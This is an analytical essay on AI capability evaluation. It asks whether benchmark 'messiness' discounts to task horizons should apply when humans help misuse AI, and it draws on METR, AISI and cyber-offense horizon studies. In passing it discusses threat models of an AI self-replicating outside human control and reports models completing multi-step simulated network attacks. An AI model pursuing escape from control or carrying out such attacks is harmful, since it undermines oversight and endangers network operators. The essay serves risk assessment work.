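# Benchmark messiness and misuse thresholds: does human help cancel the discount?

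## Task horizons, messiness and the discount

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically. The testers treat a model that scores above a threshold as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. This approach works only if performance on the benchmark carries over to tasks outside it.

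Performance on benchmarks carries over imperfectly to real projects. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions, a clear goal and a program that checks the answer, while real projects have missing information, shifting goals and sometimes opponents. AI agents (language models running inside software that lets them use tools and act over many steps) do worse on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length. One response is to apply a messiness discount, which means marking benchmark results down before comparing them with a danger threshold.

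It is less clear whether the discount belongs in assessments of misuse. An AI acting alone has to cope with the mess by itself, but a person who wants to use an AI for harm can reduce the mess by supplying missing information, dividing the work into clean pieces, and choosing a plan that involves little messy work. If that help removes most of the mess, the unadjusted benchmark result is the better guide to the danger.

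### How researchers measure a task horizon

The benchmark result is usually a task horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues developed the measure at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between a second and 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rule shown only through examples, takes about an hour. Rewriting a financial testing tool to run thirty times faster takes a working day.

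The measurement starts with people. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where Kwa and colleagues had no usable human time, as with 21 of the tasks, they estimated one. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

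p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the human time for the task. The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p = σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task horizon. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

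With a slope of 1, the formula reduces to p = h/(h + t). An agent with a two-hour horizon then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four times shorter than its 50% horizon. Real slopes are close to 1, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A horizon of two hours describes how much human labour the agent can replace, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It holds only for the kind of task in the suite. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

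Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR had estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the longest horizon it had measured at that point. That figure is much less certain than it looks. The suite had grown to about 230 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR's analyst assumed that the model had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to about 9 hours, because the fitted success curve then dropped more steeply and its midpoint moved to a shorter task length. Errors in the human times could lower the estimate by up to another 60%. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so "twelve hours" is best read as roughly 6 to 24 hours.

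### Stating a misuse threshold in expert hours

A misuse threshold is the measured capability at which testers consider a model able to give dangerous help to someone who intends harm. Developers do not necessarily express it in hours. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, summarises OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity as covering models that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or that can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions.

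To turn such a description into hours, an assessor picks a pathway, meaning a complete sequence of steps by which an actor could bring about a given harm. The assessor then identifies which parts the actor could not manage without help and estimates how long a skilled professional would need for them. If a professional would need eight hours, the threshold T is eight hours, and a model reaches it when its horizon h in that field is at least T.

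The required success rate is a separate choice. An attacker who can easily retry may need only an agent that succeeds half the time, while an operation that allows a single attempt calls for the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

Measuring capability in hours is useful because people outside the field can understand it. Sean Peters, then an independent researcher, argued in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) that a policymaker can grasp what it means for a model to complete a six-minute offensive task half the time, and can then ask when models will manage hour-long or day-long intrusions. Kwa and colleagues used one month of human work, 167 hours, as a reference point, and could not rule out that a system with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm.

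### Task horizons for offensive cyber work

Because horizons differ so much between fields, a threshold for cyberattacks needs a horizon measured on cyberattacks. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, made an early estimate by applying METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. The data were thin, as Peters acknowledged. Each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, which are security competitions where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

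In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, published a larger study for which it worked with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at a horizon of roughly three hours. Each model had a budget of two million tokens (the units of text a model reads or writes) per task. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

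The budget made a large difference. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. The 10.5-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation beyond the data, since the longest task time in the summary is 6.8 hours, and retrying only the failed tasks tends to raise a score whatever the budget. Still, the result suggests that the 3.1-hour figure is a floor, and the summary also treats it as one.

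Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published later measurements in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* They use the stricter 80% horizon and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored well above that trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Even at 80% reliability, the best cyber horizons had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon at all.

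AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second in 3 of 10. These tests are much closer to real operations than contest puzzles are, but in both cases the attacker already had a foothold and nobody was defending the network. AISI says the results don't establish how well such abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

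### What counts as messiness

A defender is one example of what benchmarks leave out. The logistic formula can't account for one, because it predicts the same success rate for any two tasks that each take a person eight hours, however different they are otherwise. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this was wrong because they kept seeing agents struggle in particular kinds of environment, such as those that gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. Agents also failed to look for information they needed. In one task the instructions referred to a software manual, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error.

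To test the suspicion, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than benchmark work. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each task in the two longer-task sets according to which features it had. A task's messiness score is the number of features present, from 0 to 16, so every feature counts equally. The features are grouped below for convenience.

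| Group | Factors | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals and missing checks | Scoring criteria not fully stated; result must serve an unstated purpose; scoring not purely automatic; no way to check the answer midway | A request for a good small language model, where a model that needs a minute per token meets the letter of the request and is useless |
| Costly mistakes | Limited resource; state hard to reset; irreversible mistakes likely | A fixed number of guesses, each of which counts against the final score |
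| A world that moves or reacts | Changing environment; opponents who exploit weak play; real-time coordination; causes hard to tell apart | A computer system that slows down now and then for reasons unrelated to the agent's changes |
| Unfamiliar or unsimplified work | Information seeking; novel situation; real-life source | Probing an unknown system to learn how it behaves |
| Work on the agent itself | Self-modification; self-improvement | Building a new tool for its own use |

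The benchmark is clean by this measure, with an average score of 3.2 and no task above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest task in the suite is less messy than a fairly ordinary piece of professional work.

They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. Across HCAST, the largest of the three task sets, success was about 8.1 percentage points lower for each additional messiness factor. The R-squared was 0.25, so the messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. Messiness therefore matters on these tasks, but most of the difference in how hard agents find tasks of equal length has other causes.

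Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but the gap did not widen over time. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 8.1 points. Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. That choice probably exaggerates the penalty, and they expected adjustments based on the penalty to work less well for models released long before or long after the analysis. The data cover models from 2023 to mid-2025, so applying the same penalty to a model from late 2026 means assuming that the earlier models' weaknesses have persisted. METR's January 2026 note still refers readers to the original analysis.

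The score is also a simple sum, so the regression cannot separate the drop in performance caused by a missing instruction from the drop caused by a hostile opponent. This is a serious gap for misuse, since a human helper can fix the first far more easily than the second. Messiness also does not always hurt performance. In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file names and made the request vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the original wording had led it to search for a report under a slightly wrong name. A separate test on METR's own code repositories suggests that missing context is one source of difficulty for agents on real work.

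### The messiness discount

A messiness discount lowers a model's measured task horizon, or raises the threshold by the same factor, because real work is messier than the benchmark. If the discount divides the horizon h by a factor d greater than 1, the model reaches the threshold T when h/d ≥ T, or equivalently when h ≥ dT. For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon exceeds an 8-hour threshold if no discount is applied. A discount factor of 4 cuts its horizon to 3 hours, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 32 hours and leaving the horizon at 12 gives the same result.

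The discount always raises the score a model must reach before anyone treats it as dangerous, so safeguards apply later. An unwarranted discount leaves a dangerous model with too few safeguards, while omitting a warranted one restricts a model that could not have done the damage.

METR's regression allows a rough estimate of the discount, though METR does not offer it as a correction factor. The estimate assumes a slope β of 1, and that length alone predicts success correctly for a task of average messiness, 3.2. A task with a score of 8 has 4.8 more messiness factors than average, which lowers success by about 39 percentage points. At the agent's measured horizon, success would drop from 50% to 11%. To get back to 50%, the task would have to be so short that length alone predicted 89%, which with a slope of 1 happens at one-eighth of the horizon. The factor d is then about 8, and a 12-hour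 horizon shrinks to an hour and a half.

The same calculation fails just beyond the range of the data. The straight line implies that an agent could not reach 50% success on a task of any length once the messiness score reaches about 9.4. This is an artefact of using a straight line, which Kwa and colleagues describe as a rough approximation. So the regression supports some discount within the benchmark's own range of messiness, but it gives no usable number for work as messy as writing a research paper.

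The case for applying a discount is strongest where an AI would act without a human partner. Kwa and colleagues name self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do. An agent attempting this would need money and computing power that it could not easily replace. People would try to shut it down, and once detected it could not simply start again. It would have no script to check whether its plan was working. Nearly all of these conditions match factors on METR's list, and METR's tasks mostly lack them.

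Kwa and colleagues also read 32 failed runs by o1 and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task too early, often submitting an answer before it had looked at all the relevant material. An agent that gives up or guesses when feedback runs out would struggle to keep working for weeks in an environment that offers hardly any. But o1 dates from 2024, and models have improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which is a reason to expect the weakness to fade. It would justify a discount for a particular generation of models, which would need to be measured again for the next.

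The benchmark itself also includes human help. Someone wrote the instructions, collected the files the agent would need, made sure that the task was possible and built the scoring. An autonomous agent in the outside world has none of that preparation, so its measured horizon will overstate what it can do there to the extent that the preparation helped. The horizon does not measure what happens when a person stays involved throughout because, as METR acknowledges, none of its tasks involves several rounds of exchange with a human.

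## Why the discount may not apply to people using AI

METR's messiness penalty comes from agents working alone. The discount may not carry over to misuse, because an operator (the human who directs the AI) can reduce the mess the agent faces.

No one appears to have published this argument in full. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. At a given task length, an AI agent working alone succeeds less often as the messiness of the task rises.
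2. An operator can remove some of that messiness by supplying context, dividing the work and checking the results.
3. A person who wants to cause a given harm can often choose among several pathways to it, and some involve less messy work than others.
4. Only messiness that the AI itself has to handle justifies a discount.
5. Therefore, a discount for misuse should reflect only the residual messiness, which is what remains for the AI after the human has supplied context, divided the work and chosen the route.

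A good deal depends on the fourth premise, even though it looks obviously true. An operator who takes over a messy part of a job still has to deal with the mess, and may not be able to.

### A smaller discount or none at all

Under the strong version of the argument, assessors of misuse should apply no discount and compare the measured horizon directly with the threshold. Under the weak version, they should apply a smaller discount than they would for an AI acting alone.

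The premises support only the weak version, because they don't specify how much of the messiness a human can remove. The strong version needs a further premise, that the remaining messiness is no higher than the benchmark's, since the measured horizon already reflects tasks with an average messiness score of 3.2. An operator who reduces a job's score from 12 to 7 has helped a lot, but the AI still faces a much messier task than is typical of the benchmark.

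The freedom to choose a pathway doesn't close this gap by itself, because the cleaner pathway may also be longer. Suppose one pathway takes 8 hours of skilled work and is messy enough to justify a discount factor of 6, while a cleaner one takes 20 hours and justifies a factor of 1.5. An agent then needs a measured horizon of 48 hours for the messy pathway and 30 hours for the clean one. The threshold should be the smallest value of T × d across the pathways open to the actor, which here is 30 hours. Considering only the messy pathway would set it too high, at 48 hours, and simply dropping the discount would set it too low, at 8. The strong version holds only if some pathway is both clean and as short as the messy one.

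Even the weak version assumes that the operator helps more than they hinder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cooperation with humans as a way for organisations to reduce failures by AI agents. It also warns that human error can compound the system's errors, and that people tend to trust AI systems too much (automation bias). An operator who misdescribes the goal or approves a wrong answer adds a problem that the agent would not have had alone. The operator and agent together need never do worse than the agent alone if the operator knows when to step aside, but a novice often won't know when to do so.

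Experiments are needed to determine whether the operator helps, and the usual measure does not show this. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test what people can do with a model instead of testing the model in isolation. They recommend comparing the performance of people alone (H), the AI alone (AI) and people with the AI (HAI). Their main measure is an uplift ratio, U = HAI/H. They also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI/max(H, AI), which exceeds 1 only if people with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

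The discount depends on how people using AI perform compared with the AI alone. If novices succeed at a messy task 5% of the time alone and 40% of the time with an AI that succeeds 50% of the time by itself, the uplift ratio is 8, which could be alarming. But the synergy ratio is 0.8, so the novices made the AI less effective, and the result doesn't support reducing the discount. A study that reports large uplift without testing the AI alone therefore can't show that human help offset the messiness.

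### Which messy features a human can remove

How much messiness a human can remove depends on its source. Kwa and colleagues did not classify their 16 factors by whether a human could remove them, so the classification below is this reference's own, and some placements are debatable.

| What can remove the factor | Factors | How | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A briefing | Scoring criteria not fully stated; result must serve an unstated purpose; information seeking | The operator says what counts as success and supplies the missing facts | The operator doesn't know either |
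| Supervision | No way to check the answer midway; scoring not purely automatic; real-life source; self-modification | The operator judges partial results, cuts the job into smaller tasks and provides tools | The operator can't tell good work from bad |
| Choice of pathway | Limited resource; state hard to reset; irreversible mistakes likely; novel situation; self-improvement | The actor picks a plan that uses familiar methods and leaves room for failed attempts | Every pathway to the harm has the feature |
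| Usually nothing | Opponents who exploit weak play; changing environment; real-time coordination; causes hard to tell apart | The target and its defenders largely determine these | |

By this count, a human could in principle remove 12 of the 16 factors. That overstates how much a given operator can help, because each removal depends on a condition. For example, a briefing removes the need for information seeking if the operator already has the facts, but an outsider often knows no more than the AI about how a particular organisation has set up its systems.

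Supervision could also remove the problem of irreversible mistakes, because an operator can insist on approving any step that can't be undone. However, Kwa and colleagues apply this label to tasks where a practitioner at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent mistake in the first half of the work. An operator less skilled than that is poorly placed to catch the AI's mistakes.

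The definition of "real-life source" excludes any task that someone has deliberately simplified into a smaller one, so dividing a job removes this factor whether or not the pieces are easier for the AI.

The factors in the last row can also disappear if the actor settles for a weak target. When AISI assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered attackers who direct a model and give it network access, and it was most confident about small, weakly defended systems. Its simulated networks had no defenders and imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. Those conditions may be fairly realistic for a criminal who will take any victim, but someone who needs to disable one particular well-guarded system would still face defenders.

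### A worked example

METR's regression can show how much the discount shrinks as an operator removes messiness factors. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks of a certain length at the average messiness score of 3.2, the 39-point penalty calculated earlier lowers its predicted success rate to 31% on tasks of the same length that score 8. If an operator removes four of the eight factors, the score falls to 4, which is 0.8 above average, and the predicted rate rises to about 64%.

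Turning these rates into a discount requires β, the slope of the success curve. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. That is reasonable for recent models. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives a slope of 0.83.

The discount factor d is the amount by which the horizon would have to shrink for length alone to predict the lower success rate. With p₀ as the success rate at average messiness and p₁ as the rate on the messier task, the logistic formula gives:

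d = [(p₀/(1 − p₀)) / (p₁/(1 − p₁))]^(1/β)

d is about 6.7 for a fall from 70% to 31% and about 1.4 for a fall from 70% to 64%. The table shows the steps in between and how each discount changes a measured horizon of 12 hours.

| Factors removed | Messiness score left | Predicted success | Discount factor | 12-hour horizon after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 31% | 6.7 | 1.8 hours |
| 1 | 7 | 39% | 4.4 | 2.7 hours |
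| 2 | 6 | 47% | 3.0 | 4.0 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 55% | 2.1 | 5.8 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 64% | 1.4 | 8.5 hours |

If the misuse threshold is 8 hours, this model counts as dangerous only in the last row. An operator who removes three factors cuts the discount by more than two-thirds, but the model stays below the threshold. So an assessor could accept every premise of the argument and still reach the same verdict as someone who applied the full discount.

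These figures are only illustrative. Like the earlier eightfold estimate, they assume that the penalties are equal and add linearly, and that length alone predicts success correctly at a score of 3.2. They also assume that the penalty still holds for the model in question. For an agent that starts at 50% instead of 70%, the same calculation gives a full discount of about 11, but the discount after removing four factors is still about 1.4. The eightfold estimate also started at 50%, but used a slope of 1.

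A less obvious assumption is that removing a factor from a task has the same effect as choosing a task that never had it. METR's regression compares different tasks, and the one time Kwa and colleagues changed the messiness of a single task, o1 did better on the messier version. They also found that messier tasks tend to be longer and that very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the regression has little data on the short, messy tasks an operator would often get by splitting up a messy job.

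The most serious problem is that tasks can score 4 for very different reasons. If the operator has removed every factor that briefing, supervision and choice can remove, the four that remain may be those in the last row of the sorting table: opponents, a changing environment, real-time coordination and causes that are hard to tell apart. The typical benchmark task gets a similar score from other factors. Kwa and colleagues describe their environments as mostly static, and none of the tasks involves another autonomous agent. The regression therefore includes hardly any data on how that combination affects performance, and the true discount could be far larger than 1.4.

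### Who holds which part of the argument

METR has long treated autonomous harm and help to human attackers as separate problems. Its 2024 example protocol for evaluating autonomy-related risks covers systems that could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck", and leaves other dangers, such as advice that lets many more people create a pandemic, to separate evaluations. The protocol also includes cases where a human starts the process, for example by stealing a model and instructing it to do damage. If that person launches an agent and walks away, the agent has to handle nearly all the messy parts of the task alone, so the case for a smaller discount applies mainly to operators who keep working with the AI.

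METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also illustrates the reasoning behind a discount. METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a 50% horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It treated such projections as rough upper limits on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. This gap was one of METR's reasons for thinking the models very unlikely to be able to sustain themselves outside human control. METR did not quantify the discount and said it had not assessed misuse.

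The same report gives evidence that human involvement does not automatically close the gap. METR cites its own study from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. Experienced open-source developers in that study gained little or no productivity from AI, even on short tasks, although they could explain the context and check the results. But the study measured how much AI sped up work people could already do, and the main worry about misuse is that AI will let people do things they otherwise couldn't.

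*The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model's safety isn't fixed, because an adversary can improve the agent built on it. The Princeton researchers found that an adversary could raise an agent's success rate on a set of security puzzles by over 40% with about $36 of computing time. This supports the point that a test score can understate the danger from a determined person. But the improvement raises the agent's horizon without making the task less messy, so an assessor should account for it separately from the discount.

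How freely an actor can choose a pathway depends partly on patience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts actors into five tiers by how long they pursue a harmful aim, from under 24 hours to six months or more. Patient actors can study a target, wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts, while someone acting on impulse has to take whatever route is available. The time a person must spend briefing and supervising an AI also limits the choice. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) recommends that evaluations include economic measures and model attackers' behaviour more realistically.

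A patient actor can also compensate for messiness without removing it, by trying again. METR's 2024 protocol scores agents by their average success because an AI that must survive on its own has to complete dozens of routine tasks in a row. METR says the relevant question for a task such as building a weapon is whether the model can succeed at least once in many attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent with the 31% success rate from the worked example would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries.

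In practice, repeated attempts are far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks close to its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. Where the agent always fails, an operator has to change something about the task or the agent, and the simplest change is to tell the agent what it doesn't know.

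## Supplying the context an agent lacks

An operator can give an agent missing context only if the operator knows it and can put it into words. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use in a task but that is not in the instructions and that most outside experts would lack. For example, a software maintainer may fix a bug quickly by remembering similar bugs, knowing where to look in the code, and knowing whether the organisation prefers a quick patch or a thorough repair. The maintainer could explain the organisation's preference in a sentence, but familiarity with the code is much harder to pass on.

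### Who holds the context and what it costs to share

An operator may need to supply four kinds of context:

| Kind of context | Who usually holds it | Cost of passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | The operator | A sentence or two |
| What counts as success | The operator in outline, people who know the field in detail | Low for the final outcome, higher for the steps on the way |
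| Facts about the target or setting | Whoever runs the target; some facts are public | Low once the operator has the facts, but getting them may be hard |
| Practical know-how | Experienced practitioners | High, because much of it is hard to write down |

People can often describe the outcome they want but not what acceptable work looks like along the way. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors grade solutions to programming problems from a METR repository. The contractors were software professionals but didn't know the project, and their scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for scores from people who maintained the code.

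Practical know-how is the hardest kind of context to pass on, and hands-on laboratory skill is an extreme case. In software, however, the agent may have more know-how than its operator, so the operator has less to supply.

Operators can reuse a briefing across sessions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes text files that programmers keep alongside their code to give AI agents the same rules each time. Reusing a briefing helps most with a series of similar jobs and least with a one-off project.

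### METR's test on its own code

Kwa and colleagues saw how much context can matter when they took five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from an internal METR repository. They recorded how long maintainers took to resolve them, gave several to outside contractors, and ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on all of them. Maintainers graded each solution from 0 to 1, as they would when reviewing a colleague's work. Four jobs have times for both groups:

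| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | Best agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes, 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Second half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, 1.0 (slightly different version) | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Change how a statistical method weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, 0.25 | 0 |

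Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. The clearest example is the job of adding comments, which was the simplest for maintainers but which no agent completed in some 30 runs. At the time, o1 had a task horizon of 39 minutes. With a slope of 1, that predicts 89% success on a five-minute task and about 30% on a 93-minute task. o1 failed all eight of its attempts at adding comments, which is very unlikely if the job was five minutes long and only somewhat unlikely if it was 93.

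The most natural explanation is that maintainers had context the contractors and agents lacked. If so, a horizon measured with outside professionals understates how far an agent falls short of an insider.

But the test doesn't show that a briefing would close the gap, because it compared informed people with uninformed people and didn't brief any agents. The contractors and agents also seemed to struggle for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools or techniques, while the agents knew them but had trouble with the wider context of a working codebase. A briefing on tools would therefore have helped the contractors more than the agents.

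Missing context alone also doesn't easily explain the agents' results on the three five-minute jobs. Contractors took similar amounts of time on all three, 69 to 93 minutes, but the best agents did well on two and failed almost completely on the third. The test included so few jobs, and used models from 2024, that it is better evidence that context matters than of how much an operator could help by supplying it.

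METR's main benchmark can't measure how much a briefing helps an agent, because nearly all its tasks need little context. For the same reason, the penalty of 8.1 percentage points per messiness factor mostly reflects difficulties other than missing context. In its January 2026 note, METR lists low context and low messiness as separate ways its tasks differ from real work. Measuring the value of a briefing requires experiments that give agents different amounts of information about the same task.

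### Giving agents the missing information

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. In one condition, agents received an incomplete request for new software and had no contact with the client. In another, they received the incomplete request but could question a simulated client, an AI with the complete requirements, before starting work. In a third, they received the complete requirements at the outset. A task counted as done only if the software passed every acceptance test.

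| Model | No contact | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The formula from the worked example converts these differences into discounts. With a slope of 1 and the success rate with complete requirements as the baseline, having no contact with the client is equivalent to dividing either model's horizon by about 47. When the agents could ask questions, the factor fell to 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.8 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Conversation therefore removed most of the discount, but what remained would still reduce a 12-hour horizon to between three and four hours, which is enough to change a verdict.

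The factor of 47 probably overstates how much missing context hurts an agent outside the benchmark. The acceptance tests depended on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent that guessed differently would fail even if its software did something useful. About a quarter of the jobs failed even with complete requirements, which shows that the work itself was hard.

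Some kinds of missing information lower agents' success rates more than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each in four agent programs, on 48 computer tasks with one kind of information removed at a time. Average success was 76.5% with full instructions. It fell to 12.5% when the goal was missing and to 19.4% when the agents lacked information about inputs, sources or the working environment. Each run had a five-minute limit and included tools meant to distract the agent, so agents with more time to search might have recovered more.

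When the instructions left out constraints, such as rules about which data the agent could use, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But every finished run broke a rule that the agent didn't know about, and Huang and colleagues count those runs as failures. For misuse, the completion rate may be more relevant, because someone who intends harm may not care whether the agent respects access rules. That rate would overstate success where the missing constraint matters to the operator, such as a need to avoid attention.

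Other information does not matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed goals, constraints, inputs and context from long tasks, ran agents to see which omissions changed the result, and classified some of the omissions as benign.

Briefings can also fail to help. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied the files that programmers write to introduce agents to a codebase. On 138 tasks from 12 software projects, files written by the developers raised success by an average of 2.4%, which was not statistically significant, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by AI had no significant effect on success either, and raised costs by more than 20%.

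This result is compatible with the large gains in *SWE-Clar*. Gloaguen and colleagues gave every agent a detailed description of the problem and the expected behaviour, so the agents already knew the purpose and what counted as success. The files mainly added conventions and an overview of code the agents could read for themselves. A briefing seems to help most when it contains information the agent can't find on its own, and the researchers recommend leaving out anything the codebase already makes clear.

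### Whether newer agents find context themselves

Agents have become better at finding information they can access. The models Kwa and colleagues studied up to early 2025 often failed to look for it. In one security puzzle, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding, and even the best models tried one encoding after another. The researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

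The late-2025 models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested were much better at this, at least in ordinary programming. In 97% of cases the agent opened or edited at least one of the files changed in the real solution, and an overview of the code didn't help it reach those files meaningfully sooner. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents that gathered context before editing succeeded more consistently, but this correlation doesn't establish that gathering context caused the success.

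Agents are worse at recognising when they can't find the information themselves and need to ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Four leading models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but between 1% and 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

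These tasks were designed to be a hard test of asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues accepted only gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing, and the simulated human answered only questions aimed at a specific gap. But in *AM-Bench* too, agents in three of the four agent programs requested clarification in only about one in ten of the runs where information was unclear or missing.

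An operator can partly correct this by telling the agent to ask. Li and colleagues explicitly told nine recent models to ask, and the models completed between 39% and 67% of the jobs, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing the most. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. Training may also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well-aimed questions, and it improved at both asking and completing tasks. A discount based on agents' reluctance to ask may therefore soon be outdated.

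### When more context makes things worse

A wrong hint can be worse than none. In the test with scrambled file names, the changes slowed people down but helped o1. The original question from Kwa and colleagues referred to "the AR report", but the document was named "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The altered question said only that the answer was in one of the documents, and o1 searched more broadly.

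Useful file names save people from opening documents one by one, but matter less to an agent that can search the text of all the documents at once. An operator who tidies up a task as they would for a person may therefore fix something that was never a problem for the AI. But the test used one task and one model, with about a hundred runs in all, so chance could account for the rise in o1's success rate. It also changed the file names and the hint together, so their effects can't be separated.

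Operators can make the same kind of mistake as whoever wrote "AR report". Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow written guidance closely. When a file mentioned a software tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. This helps if the guidance is right, but it also means that an operator's mistake is likely to shape the agent's work.

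### Operators who don't have the answers

The simulated humans in these experiments were unusually well informed. In *SWE-Clar*, the client had the complete requirements, and a second AI checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. This is a fair model of someone commissioning software, because the client decides what the software should do, but a poor model of an outsider attacking an organisation. When the agent needs facts about the target, the condition without client contact may be the closer comparison.

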